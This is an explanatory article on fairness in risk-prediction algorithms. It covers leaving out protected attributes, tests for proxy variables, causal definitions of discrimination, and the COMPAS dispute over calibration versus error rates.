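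Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, use college admissions to make a broader case against leaving out protected inputs. They predicted applicants' college grades from nationally representative data on students. According to a passage from the paper quoted in Phenomenal World's *Visible Constraint*, including race raised the predicted grades of the students a college would admit and could also raise the share of them who were Black.

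Both can improve because the same fact may predict grades differently in different groups. Suppose that admission test scores predict college grades less accurately for Black applicants than for white applicants, and that school grades predict them more accurately. A model without race uses one set of weights, which mostly suit the larger white group. It may therefore rank a Black applicant with a good test score above another Black applicant who has better school grades and would do better at college. A college that wants to admit more Black students can rank each group separately and take more people from the top of the Black list, which is in a better order when the model includes race.

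Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that fairness concerns should change how a college uses predictions but not how it makes them. Rambachan, Kleinberg and Mullainathan later applied the same principle to algorithms in general. The argument is sound if the label is right and the decision-maker is willing and legally able to set different cut-offs for different groups. A court that must apply one cut-off to everyone cannot make that adjustment, so if using race as an input raises a group's scores, more of its members will be above the cut-off.

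### When leaving an attribute out narrowed the gap

The legal article *Race-Aware Algorithms* describes a consensus that withholding race or sex from a model will not prevent discriminatory effects and could make them worse in some cases. Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, agree that leaving out protected inputs does not guarantee fairness, but argue that researchers have underrated the practice. They measure the selection-rate gap, which is the difference between two groups in the share of people who get a favourable prediction.

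Their simplest example predicts whether people in New York earn more than $50,000, first from education and sex and then from education alone.

| | Education and sex | Education only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Men predicted to earn over $50,000 | 47.7% | 38.9% |
| Women predicted to earn over $50,000 | 21.2% | 44.9% |
| Accuracy | 70.0% | 69.9% |

When sex was an input, a man needed an associate's degree for a favourable prediction and a woman needed a master's. When sex was left out, both needed the same education, and more women than men qualified because more women had advanced degrees. The gap went from 26.5 points in men's favour to 6 points in women's, and accuracy fell by only 0.1 points.

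A model can change this many decisions with so little loss of accuracy because many people are near the cut-off. If 51 of 100 similar people earn more than $50,000, predicting that they all do is right 51 times, and predicting that none do is right 49 times. Höltgen and Oliver prove that the predictions of equally accurate models can differ most when many cases are this close to the cut-off.

Logistic regression can make the problem worse, because it adds or subtracts a fixed amount for group membership before converting the total into a probability. An adjustment that lowers a 95% prediction to 90% would lower a 68% prediction to 50%. Even a modest average difference between groups can therefore move many people across a 50% cut-off.

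Höltgen and Oliver also calculate how much the gap would shrink if a developer set the weight on group membership to zero and left the other weights unchanged. In a fuller income model, the penalty for being a woman kept 6.9% of the whole sample below the cut-off. Women made up 48% of the sample, so removing the penalty would raise their selection rate by about 14 percentage points. This calculation does not cover retraining, which could shift some of the penalty to other inputs.

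Separate retraining tests used two US census datasets with more than a million people each and Swiss records of 69,372 unemployed people. The models were logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees, a method that combines many small decision trees. Leaving out the protected attribute lowered accuracy by less than 1% or sometimes improved it, while the selection-rate gap shrank by roughly 15% to 80%. Removing sex produced the largest reductions, and removing race from the census models reduced the gap by about 20%.

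One practical case is the AMS algorithm, which Austria's employment service planned to use to allocate job training. It sorts job seekers by their chances of finding work and offers expensive training only to the middle group. The published model subtracts points for being a woman, and subtracts more from women, but not men, who have care obligations. It put 5% of women and 3% of men in the lowest group, which gets no training. Defenders said the model reflected people's real chances on the labour market.

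Höltgen and Oliver did not have the Austrian data, so they built a similar system from the Swiss records. It denied training to people with less than a 25% predicted chance of working at least six of the next 24 months.

| Model | Men denied training | Women denied training | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression with gender | 1.6% | 2.2% | 0.680 |
| Logistic regression without gender | 1.7% | 2.0% | 0.680 |
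| Boosted trees with gender | 3.9% | 8.3% | 0.700 |
| Boosted trees without gender | 4.5% | 6.1% | 0.697 |

Leaving gender out of the boosted-tree model cut the gap from 4.4 points to 1.6. The comparison does not show whether the additional women would benefit from training, because neither model predicts the effect of training. A smaller selection-rate gap can also make things worse, as it would in the cancer study if it meant that doctors screened fewer of the people who later became ill. Höltgen and Oliver recommend building models both with and without the protected attribute and requiring a reason for including it.

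### Neighbourhood and income in COMPAS

The most detailed comparison for criminal risk scores concerns where defendants live. In *Predictive Power at What Cost?*, Jabri (2019) studied the COMPAS scores of 4,775 men arrested in Broward County, Florida. On average, Black defendants lived in census tracts where 61% of residents were Black, compared with 23% for white defendants.

COMPAS's formula is secret, so Jabri estimated what goes into it. She first used age, charges and criminal history to explain the scores, then added either the defendant's census tract or five facts about it, such as its racial make-up and poverty rate. Neighbourhood accounted for about 3% to 7% of the variation in scores that her models could explain, but 19% to 24% of the difference between Black and white defendants' average scores. Moving from a neighbourhood at the 25th percentile to one at the 75th raised a score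 about as much as four prior offences.

She then used half the sample to estimate how much neighbourhood contributed to the scores, and subtracted that amount from the scores of the other half. She flagged almost the same number of people as before, using the cutoff between COMPAS's "low" and "medium" categories, and checked who was re-arrested within two years.

| | COMPAS as it is | Neighbourhood subtracted |
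| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct predictions, everyone | 62.8% | 62.5% |
| False positive rate, Black defendants | 50.7% | 47.5% |
| False positive rate, white defendants | 21.9% | 27.1% |
| False positive rate, defendants with a public defender | 48.1% | 47.6% |
| False positive rate, other defendants | 28.6% | 29.8% |

Removing neighbourhood narrowed the racial gap in false positive rates from 28.8 to 20.4 percentage points and lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. More of the narrowing came from additional false positives among white defendants than from fewer among Black defendants. When the adjustment used each census tract separately instead of the five facts, removing neighbourhood slightly improved accuracy, probably because many tracts had too few defendants for a reliable estimate.

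The experiment has two weaknesses. Neighbourhood may be a proxy for questionnaire answers that Jabri could not see, such as whether a defendant's friends have been arrested, so deleting only the questions about place might narrow the gap less. She also subtracted neighbourhood's contribution without refitting the model. If a vendor dropped the input and retrained, part of the gap might return through other inputs.

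Jabri assumes that police are equally likely to arrest people of any race who commit an offence. If police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, some of the small gain in accuracy from using neighbourhood as an input comes from predicting police activity, which strengthens the case for leaving that input out.

Court files rarely record income, so Jabri used having a public defender as a sign of low income. In her own models of re-arrest, neither this measure nor neighbourhood added much predictive power, almost none in either case. Most of it came from age and prior offences. An agency would therefore lose little accuracy by leaving out a similar measure of income, but the gap between poorer and richer defendants is unlikely to close. Leaving out neighbourhood reduced that gap in false positive rates only from 19.5 points to 17.8.

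The closest evidence on employment is Skeem and Lowenkamp's breakdown of the federal probation tool. Dropping the tool's education and employment questions could narrow the gap between Black and White people's scores by about 28% at first, but retraining would probably shift some of those questions' weight to criminal history. The breakdown had no separate category for housing, so an agency that asks about housing would have to run its own comparison.

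### Why the results differ

Whether leaving out a protected input helps a group depends partly on what a high score leads to. The Austrian system denies training to people with the highest predicted risk of unemployment, so leaving out gender gives more women access. If the service instead reserved training for those people, leaving gender out of the boosted-tree model would cut the share of women who got it from 8.3% to 6.1%.

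The other thing to check is whether the group has more or fewer recorded outcomes than other people with the same remaining inputs. Together these facts usually determine who gains:

| Compared with similar people, the group has | If a high score brings a burden | If a high score brings help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More recorded outcomes | Exclusion spares some members the burden, as for women in the job-training model | Exclusion costs some members help, as for Black participants in the cancer study |
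| Fewer recorded outcomes | Exclusion puts the burden on more members, as for women in Pennsylvania's sentencing tool | Exclusion brings help to more members, for example patients whose care costs less than that of equally sick people |

Whether the group deserves that gain or loss depends on the label. Black participants in the cancer study did have a higher risk, so a model that ignored race missed people who needed screening. But a group with a higher re-arrest rate may not have a higher risk of reoffending. Danesi and colleagues recommend first training a model on all the relevant variables, including sensitive ones, so that developers do not overlook patterns in minority groups. This is good advice for an investigation, because comparing models with and without the sensitive variables requires building both, but it is not a sufficient reason to use the full model in court when the label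 is re-arrest.

Leaving out a protected input changes less when the remaining inputs predict it well. Users' activity on Facebook seems to identify gender almost perfectly, so leaving gender out had little effect. The cancer model used inputs such as age, smoking and past screening, which are probably much weaker signs of race, so removing race had a visible effect, which in that case was harmful.

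Researchers can also reach opposite conclusions about the same model by choosing different measures. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) built several models to predict whether cancer would return after surgery in 4,230 patients. They flagged patients with a predicted risk above 5% for closer monitoring. Each gap below is the difference between the best and worst results among four racial and ethnic groups.

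| Measure | Race left out | Race included | Separate model for each group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gap in false positive rates | 5.6 points | 17.8 points | 24.1 points |
| Gap in the share of recurrences missed | 8.9 points | 7.6 points | 1.2 points |
| Gap in AUC | 0.073 | 0.047 | 0.072 |

The model without race was the fairest of the three when judged by false positives, but the least fair when judged by missed recurrences. It was also poorly calibrated for Black patients, with predictions too high for those at low risk and too low for those at high risk. Including race largely corrected this.

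Some of these differences are uncertain because few patients in the smaller groups had a recurrence. The trade-off is clearest for Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients. With race included, the model missed 1.6% of their recurrences instead of 10.0%, but their false positive rate rose from 64.4% to 81.9%. Khor and colleagues consider a missed recurrence far worse than an unnecessary test, which favours including race. In a bail hearing, a false positive can mean jail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble, so a court with the same figures could reasonably choose the model without race.

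## Testing the remaining inputs for proxies

Facebook's audience-building tool did not use gender as an input, but it still built audiences that were almost entirely one gender because users' other data revealed their gender. An agency can check its own inputs for this problem before it uses a score, but it needs a sample of people whose group it knows or can estimate.

### Predicting the protected attribute

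The broadest test is to train a second model that predicts the protected attribute from the inputs to the score:

1. Take a sample of people like those the agency will assess, with exactly the inputs that the score will use.
2. Train a model on part of the sample to predict each person's group. It should be at least as flexible as the scoring model, because boosted trees can find combinations that a linear model misses.
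3. Calculate the AUC on the rest of the sample.

In the North and South example, 80% of each group lives in its main neighbourhood, so neighbourhood alone predicts group with an AUC of 0.80. Ceccon and colleagues' results ranged from 0.68 to over 0.99, depending on the data.

Whether an input is a proxy also depends on the place. Tschantz imagines an input whose correlation with a protected attribute is absent worldwide, strong in the United States, absent in Georgia and strong in Atlanta. A court in Atlanta would learn little from the national correlation.

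Two groups' scores can differ even when the AUC is low. If only 60% of each group lived in its main neighbourhood, the AUC would be 0.60, but the groups' average scores would still differ by 1.2 points because of unequal recording between the neighbourhoods.

A high AUC also does not prove that the score uses the attribute. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) points out that with enough inputs, a model can predict almost any protected attribute. The agency can better judge whether the score uses the attribute by measuring how strongly the finished score is associated with group. In *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, a model's predicted rates of violent crime in communities were more strongly correlated with racial make-up than the recorded rates were, with squared correlations of 0.65 and 0.48.

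### Testing inputs one at a time

To find out which inputs are responsible, the agency can test each one separately. The usual measures are correlation and mutual information. Mutual information is 0 if an input provides no information about the attribute and 1 if the two are interchangeable. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) calculated it for the Adult census data. The strongest candidate proxy for sex was a person's relationship to the head of the household, at only 0.271. But nearly everyone recorded as "husband" was male and nearly everyone recorded as "wife" was female. Both men and women gave the other answers, such as "unmarried", which brought the average down.

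Averages are even less useful when the value that reveals group membership is rare. Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 defendants belong to group B, and 100 defendants live on one housing estate, 83 of them from group B. Living on the estate has a correlation of only 0.16 with group and an AUC of 0.52, because living elsewhere reveals almost nothing about the other 9,900 defendants' group. A flexible model could still learn to treat those 100 residents differently.

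Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a test for such cases. Sharma works for Upstart, a US online lending company that funded the research and has patent applications pending on the methods. The test looks for the value, or range of values, with the highest share of group members, and flags the input if that share is at least

T = Bp / (1 − p + Bp)

Here p is the group's share of the whole population, and B is the strength of evidence that the agency requires before it calls something a proxy. The formula comes from Bayes' rule. If p is 0.2, the odds that a random person belongs to the group are 1 to 4. Evidence of strength 19 multiplies those odds by 19, to 19 to 4, which is a probability of 19/23, so T is 0.83. With the same B, T is 0.95 for a group that makes up half the population and 0.37 for one that makes up 3%.

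The threshold has to vary because a fixed one would be unfair to small groups. If the agency required a 95% share for every group, an input would need evidence of strength 19 to count as a proxy for a group that makes up half the population, but about 614 for a group that makes up 3%.

Sharma compared the test with average measures on artificial data for 10,000 people, a fifth of whom belonged to the group. Each input below had a range or value in which about 83% of people belonged to the group.

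| Where the input reveals group membership | Highest group share found | AUC | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Increasingly, from low values to high ones | 81% | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| Only in a band near the middle, holding a tenth of people | 78% | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| Only in a rare value, held by 1% of people | 74% | 0.51 | 0.16 |

AUC and correlation detected the first input but almost entirely missed the second. The estimated group shares were fairly similar for all three, though they averaged slightly below the 83% threshold, so the test would often miss a proxy of exactly this strength.

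On the Adult data, with B set at 19, the test flagged "husband" and "wife". It also flagged work in private households (94% of the 242 workers were women) and several countries of birth, including Jamaica (93% of the 106 people born there were Black). Birth in Jamaica had an AUC of 0.50 as a predictor of being Black, so an agency that looked only at AUC would have dismissed it.

The agency has to decide how finely to divide a numerical input such as age. Narrow ranges reveal smaller pockets but produce more false alarms, because the few people in a range may all belong to the same group by chance. Sharma therefore recommends comparing the lower end of each share's margin of error with the threshold T. The housing estate's share, 83 out of 100, is just above the threshold, but the lower end of its margin is about 76%, so this more cautious test would not flag it.

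The choice of B matters more. Group B makes up 80% of South and half of the whole population, so living in South is evidence of strength 4. With B at 19, the test would pass neighbourhood, even though neighbourhood preserved a difference of 2.16 to 3.6 points between the groups' scores. With B at 3, which Sharma uses in another experiment, T would be 0.75 and the test would flag it. A high B works for finding values that practically identify someone's group, but an agency worried about gaps in average scores needs a lower B or a different test.

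### Adjusting a flagged input

Lenders usually delete an input that they consider a proxy. Sharma suggests changing its values instead. A second model, which Sharma calls an adjuster, uses a person's other inputs to calculate how much to add to or subtract from the flagged one. During training, the adjuster uses people's group membership to lower the highest group share in any range, and a penalty discourages large changes. The scoring model then receives the adjusted value. Unlike Johndrow and Lum's transformation, this method doesn't require knowing a person's group to calculate their score.

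In the artificial data, every flagged input passed the test after adjustment. When the input was a strong predictor of the outcome, the adjusted version kept 68% to 90% of the AUC that deleting it would have lost. Adding random noise also made the input less revealing but destroyed more of the useful information.

Sharma also tried the method on California census data, with a model that predicted incomes above $50,000. With B at 3, education was a proxy for the census category "some other race", because that group made up 12% of the sample but about 29% of people without a high school diploma. Deleting education lowered the AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. Neural network adjustments that noticeably reduced the group share kept 51% to 89% of that difference, depending on the penalty.

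These results cover how much an input reveals about a protected one and how accurate the model remains, not the gap between groups' scores. The method would also be awkward to explain in court, because the model could use different arrest numbers for two defendants who each have three prior arrests if their other inputs differ. Sharma does not claim that an adjusted input complies with discrimination law.

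### Combinations that single tests miss

Several inputs can each pass the test and still identify a group when combined, a limit that Sharma acknowledges. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a boys' school that later admitted girls. Neither having attended the school nor being over a certain age reveals a person's sex, but everyone who meets both conditions is a man.

Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, search for such combinations with logic instead of averages. They first find rules that hold without exception in the data. In a German credit dataset, no woman was both single and borrowing to buy a car, so those two facts together imply that an applicant is male. They then look for a smallest set of facts that guarantees the model's decision about one person. For one applicant whom the model rated a good credit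 risk, the set did not mention gender but included being single and buying a car, so it could apply only to men.

This method can explain an individual decision, which an AUC for the whole population cannot. Its weakness is that it finds only rules without exceptions. One single woman with a car loan would break the rule, and in a small dataset she may be missing by chance. For a court database, it is more practical to check combinations by predicting the attribute from all the inputs together, then looking more closely at the people whose group the model predicts with near certainty.

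### Does the suspected proxy affect the score?

Datta and colleagues say that a model uses a proxy only if some step in its calculation is strongly associated with the protected attribute and also influences the final decision. To measure influence, they replace the step's output for one person with its output for another person chosen at random, leave everything else unchanged, and record how often the final decision changes.

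A test for proxies can examine steps inside the model, because the decisions alone may not reveal a proxy. In one example, a bank uses zip codes to pick out white applicants, then disguises this by also making offers to people with little interest in a loan. The offers no longer correlate with race, but an intermediate step in the bank's decision still sorts people by race.

For a more realistic case, they removed gender from the Adult data and trained a decision tree to predict income. The tree's first question was about relationship to the head of the household, which was strongly associated with gender and influential in the predictions. Their repair program replaced a later question, about education, with a fixed answer. This greatly reduced the influence of the relationship question, although that question stayed in the tree.

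A person still has to decide which proxies are acceptable. In a Japanese credit dataset, a model that did not use gender as an input relied on whether applicants had a job, which was weakly associated with gender. Datta and colleagues suggest that a lender could defend this as relevant to repayment. Their program also needs access to the model's code, which a vendor may keep secret, and it can miss many weak proxies that together have a large effect.

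*Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* solves that last problem for linear models by searching all weighted combinations of inputs. It applies the method to the Strategic Subject List, which Chicago's police used to estimate people's risk of involvement in a shooting. The real formula was unavailable, so the researchers, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, built a linear copy that explained about 80% of the variation in scores. Among 290,085 Black and white people, combinations whose squared correlation with race was at least 0.05 had almost no influence on the copy's scores. Gang membership was the single input most strongly linked to race. When the researchers treated its use as justified, the remaining proxies were even weaker.

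The finding is of limited reassurance because the search compares only people who are already on the list, so it cannot detect inequality in how they got there. Treating gang membership as justified also assumes that police record it evenly.

### Which causal paths are acceptable?

Association and influence do not show why an input is linked to race. Prior convictions could differ between groups because of poverty, policing or sentencing, and officials may accept some of these reasons but not others. A causal diagram shows these reasons as arrows, each meaning that one thing affects another. For example, race affects police attention, which affects convictions, which affect the score.

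*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways of judging such paths. A sceptic objects to every path from the protected attribute to the score unless it passes through something people accept as a fair explanation. The paper cites a study of admissions at Berkeley, which admitted a smaller share of women than men overall because women applied to more competitive departments. Within departments, women were admitted at a slightly higher rate. Someone who considers choice of department a fair explanation will find no discrimination on that path. Under the more permissive approach, every path is acceptable unless it passes through something people have labelled a proxy.

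The sceptical approach requires officials to specify what they accept as a fair explanation. If they accept prior convictions, they also accept whatever produced them, including unequal policing. To accept only the part that reflects conduct, they would have to add conduct to the diagram as a separate item, and no database records it fully.

Kilbertus and colleagues also show that deleting a proxy is not enough if the proxy affects other inputs. Suppose that heavier patrols add two arrests to the record of the average person in South. Deleting neighbourhood leaves those arrests in the score. A developer could instead keep neighbourhood and use it to subtract two arrests from each South resident's total. The developer would have to set this correction by hand, because a model trained on arrest records would tend to use neighbourhood to add to those totals.

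*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) applies a stricter standard to individuals. A prediction is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group and had everything affected by group membership changed too. In the paper's example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars without considering race overcharges that group. In a linear model, including race corrects the error, because the model can then separate the effect of race on car color from the effect of aggressive driving.

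The simplest way to meet this standard is to use only inputs that the protected attribute does not affect. For race, that would rule out nearly everything in a risk score except age. Kusner and colleagues propose estimating hidden causes instead. In their policing example, the analyst would model how enforcement differs between neighbourhoods and base predictions on those differences rather than on the neighbourhood itself.

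These tests require whoever draws the diagram to be right about every arrow, including the ones left out, and about how strong each effect is. They also require treating race as something that could change in one person's life, an idea some philosophers and social scientists reject as meaningless. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) lists the need for a valid diagram as a practical limit on the sceptical test. More data does not remove the difficulty, because two diagrams, one with an unacceptable path and one without, can produce identical data, as Kilbertus and colleagues prove. An agency should use these tests only where it has outside evidence for the important arrows, such as the Seattle research that compared drug arrests with drug dealing.

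### What counts as a proxy?

The procedures can give different results for the same input, partly because people define "proxy" differently. Tschantz compared the definitions and concluded that no single one is correct and that each addresses a different concern.

In the loosest sense, a proxy is any input that correlates with a protected attribute. Prince and Schwarcz also require that the input help predict the outcome only because of that correlation. Their clearest example is a life insurer that may not use genetic information but notices who belongs to a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, objects that this definition leaves out zip codes in lending. A zip code predicts repayment partly because it reflects wealth, so it would still be useful if the lender also knew everyone's race. Some scholars would still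 count it as a proxy because past discrimination explains why zip code and race are linked.

US constitutional law focuses on motive. Massachusetts gave veterans preference for state jobs when nearly 98% of veterans were men. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that this was not sex discrimination, because legislators had not adopted the rule to exclude women. By that standard, a model that learns its own proxies almost never discriminates, because no person chose them to exclude a group.

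Weerts and colleagues explain that under European law, a rule can count as direct discrimination, whatever its motive, if it relies on something "inextricably linked" to a protected attribute. British judges require that everyone the rule disadvantages has the attribute. In the leading case, a swimming pool gave free entry to people of state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men, so the only people who lost out because of the difference were men aged 60 to 64. The EU's court has been somewhat more flexible. The classification matters because an agency can defend indirect discrimination as justified but can rarely defend direct discrimination that way.

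Prior convictions are a proxy for race under some of these definitions but not others:

| An input is a proxy for race if... | Verdict on prior convictions |
| --- | --- |
| it correlates with race | A proxy wherever racial groups have different records |
| it correlates with race and influences the score | A proxy in most risk tools, unless officials accept it as justified |
| it predicts the outcome only through race | Not a proxy if it also predicts re-arrest among people of the same race, as criminal history did in Skeem and Lowenkamp's study |
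| someone chose it for its link with race | Not a proxy without evidence of that motive |
| past discrimination explains its link with race | A proxy to the extent that unequal policing or sentencing caused the difference |
| everyone it disadvantages belongs to one race | Not a proxy, because people of every race have convictions |

Hellman argues that examples cannot settle which definition is right, because the question is whether an agency should treat the input as if it were race. That depends on why the law protects race. In Hellman's view, it does so because unequal treatment by race tends to demean people, so an input counts as a proxy if using it sends a similar message. Zip codes in lending plausibly qualify because the public associates them with a history of racial exclusion. Prior convictions are harder to classify, since punishing people more for past crimes has an obvious meaning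 unrelated to race.

*Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) argues that US law has no clear test for proxies. It proposes comparing whole algorithms and, when two predict equally well, preferring the one whose inputs carry less information about race. Developers can do this before philosophers agree on what a proxy is. Instead of disputing whether to use criminal history, they can choose between ways of counting it, such as the scales that Skeem and Lowenkamp compared. But accuracy is measured against the recorded outcome. If that outcome is re-arrest, part of any accuracy lost by switching scales may have come from predicting what police do.

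## Comparing scores and errors between groups

Testing inputs for proxies can show how a score might disadvantage a group. To find out whether the score does, an agency has to compare the scores and later outcomes of people in different groups, so it needs to know each person's group even if the model never uses that information. A sensible arrangement is to keep race in a separate file that testers can link to the scores but the scoring software cannot read.

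COMPAS does not take race as an input. Journalists could still compare its results by race in Broward County, Florida, because the sheriff's office recorded the race of the people it booked into jail. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, they obtained the scores of 18,610 people scored in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 who were assessed before trial, and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. About 4% of the matches in a random sample were wrong.

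The article by Angwin and colleagues opened with two people arrested over goods worth about $80. A Black 18-year-old with a juvenile record scored 8 out of 10 and had no new charges two years later. A white 41-year-old with convictions for armed robbery scored 3 and later went to prison for breaking into a warehouse. Any imperfect score will produce some pairs like this, so only counts for whole groups can reveal a pattern. These are ProPublica's results for the defendants it followed for two years, treating a score of 5 or more as a flag:

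| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Selection rate | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| Share of flagged people with a new arrest | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |

The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool did not flag.

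### Selection rates

COMPAS flagged 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants. A gap like this in selection rates shows which group bears more of the consequences of a score. An agency can calculate the gap without waiting two years for outcomes, and can include everyone it scores, even people it later detains.

Even a flawless model flags groups at different rates when their base rates differ, so the gap in flagging rates does not show that the scores are wrong. Rates can also be equal when the selection is unfair, for example if an agency flags the riskiest people in one group and picks people at random in the other.

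### Calibration and predictive value

Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that the journalists had used the wrong measure. It preferred the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who have the recorded outcome. The PPV was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white ones, so a flag indicated roughly the same chance of the recorded outcome in both groups.

A PPV is calculated for everyone above the cut-off together, while a full calibration test compares groups at each score. Wu and colleagues use "calibration" for equal PPVs, but the two tests can produce different results. Among defendants whom COMPAS rated low risk, with scores of 1 to 4, 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white ones were arrested again. White defendants' scores were concentrated at the bottom of the scale, so the average Black defendant in this category probably had a higher score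 than the average white one. Comparing defendants with the same score would remove that effect.

A calibration gap means that the same score corresponds to different outcome rates in different groups. COMPAS had a clear gap by sex. Among people it rated high risk, 61% of men had a new arrest within two years, compared with 48% of women. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

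A score can pass a calibration test because it matches unequal records, and still misstate behaviour, as in the example of groups A and B. A calibrated score can also ignore useful information. Suppose half of a group has a 20% risk and the other half a 60% risk. A score of 40% for everyone would be calibrated, but a cut-off of 35% would flag the whole group, including the low-risk half.

Sample size matters too. If a share q comes from n people, its 95% margin of error is roughly:

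±1.96 × √(q(1 − q) / n)

For a PPV, n is the number of people flagged, not the number in the whole study. COMPAS flagged 854 white defendants, so the PPV of 59% for that group has a margin of error of about 3 points. The gap between the two groups' PPVs is 4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 8. The data are therefore compatible with equal PPVs or with a gap of several points.

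### False positives and false negatives

Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 45% of the Black defendants and 23% of the white ones. Among those with a new arrest, it had not flagged 28% of the Black defendants and 48% of the white ones. The journalists based their charge of bias on these differences. When they counted only scores of 8 or more as flags, Black defendants were three times as likely as white ones to be falsely flagged.

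The false positive rates differ by 21 points, with a confidence interval from 18 to 25, so chance cannot explain the difference. A smaller agency might not be able to rule out chance. With only 100 people in each group who had no new arrest, it could estimate each group's false positive rate only to within 8 to 10 points.

Error rates show which group bears more of the mistakes, but not whether the tool gave different scores to equally risky people, because people who were not re-arrested did not all have the same risk beforehand. ProPublica also ran a regression that adjusted for earlier crimes, age, sex and later re-arrest, and found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score. This does not settle whether equally risky people got different scores, because adjusting for whether someone was re-arrested is not the same as adjusting for how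 likely that was.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in the dataset. The records ended on April 1, 2016, so people scored after April 1, 2014 could not be followed for two full years. ProPublica's journalists left those people out if they had no new arrest but kept them if they had one. Correcting this lowers the overall two-year re-arrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

The correction barely changes the error rates, because each is calculated among people with the same outcome, but it lowers the PPV, which depends on the mix of outcomes. If the overall false positive rate stayed at 32% and the false negative rate at 37%, the PPV for all defendants would fall from 61% to about 52%. The racial gap in error rates remains, but a flag becomes weaker evidence that a defendant will reoffend.

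### Ranking within and across groups

COMPAS ranked Black and white defendants about equally well within their own groups. ProPublica calculated a version of AUC that accounts for how long each person was free, and got 62.3% for Black defendants and 62.5% for white ones. Northpointe's study had found 67% and 69%. Northpointe criticised ProPublica for including people with less than two years of follow-up in this analysis. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered that the method allows for differences in follow-up time.

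Ranking within groups leaves out the comparisons between a Black defendant and a white one. These can be estimated from ProPublica's counts by treating COMPAS as a two-level score, flagged or not, and counting ties as half:

| Person with a new arrest | Person without one | Chance that COMPAS ranks the first person higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black | Black | 64% |
| White | White | 64% |
| Black | White | 74% |
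| White | Black | 54% |

When a white person was later rearrested and a Black person was not, COMPAS did little better than guessing at which of the two should have the higher risk score. An agency that calculated AUC only within each group would miss this.

A gap in either kind of AUC does not prove that a model treats a group unfairly. AUC within a group depends partly on how much its members differ, because similar people are hard to rank. AUC across groups depends on the groups' base rates, which also explain much of the difference in false positive rates.

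### Why COMPAS could pass one test and fail another

In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published an identity that connects the measures in the COMPAS dispute:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, FNR is the false negative rate, and p is the group's base rate. The identity involves no assumptions about the model, because it follows from how these measures are defined. Take two groups of 1,000 people, and suppose that PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.4 in both:

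| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged (60% of them, since FNR is 0.4) | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged (two for every three correct flags, since PPV is 0.6) | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 0.40 | 120/700 = 0.17 |

The group with the higher base rate has more correct flags, so at the same PPV it also has more wrong ones. It also has fewer people who do not reoffend, so a larger share of them are wrongly flagged.

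To lower the first group's false positive rate to 0.17, the agency would have to accept a difference between the groups in PPV or FNR. If it kept FNR at 0.4, the first group's PPV would have to rise to 0.78, so 78% of flagged people in that group would reoffend, compared with 60% in the other. If it kept PPV at 0.6, the first group's FNR would have to rise to 0.74, so the tool would miss about three-quarters of the people in that group who reoffend. Improving the software would not remove this trade-off unless its predictions became perfect. With imperfect predictions, all three measures can match only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool flags none of the people who reoffend.

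The identity explains much of the COMPAS dispute. If white defendants had had the same base rate as Black defendants, with their own PPV and FNR unchanged, their false positive rate would have been 38% instead of 23%. That difference accounts for about 15 points of the 21-point gap in false positive rates between the groups. ProPublica and Northpointe could therefore both report correct figures and still disagree about whether the tool was fair.

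### The objection to error rates

Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel, who study algorithms in public policy, object to using error rates as a test of bias at all. They argue that a group's error rates depend on where its members' risks lie relative to the cut-off. Suppose that a tool knows everyone's true risk, which is either 20% or 60%, and flags anyone above 50%:

| | Group C | Group D |
| --- | --- | --- |
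| People with a 20% risk | 800 | 500 |
| People with a 60% risk | 200 | 500 |
| Base rate | 28% | 40% |
| Selection rate | 20% | 50% |
| PPV | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 80/720 = 11% | 200/600 = 33% |
| False negative rate | 160/280 = 57% | 100/400 = 25% |

The tool treats people with the same risk identically, but the false positive rate is three times as high in group D. A 12-point difference in base rates also becomes a 30-point difference in selection rates, because the cut-off completely separates the two kinds of people.

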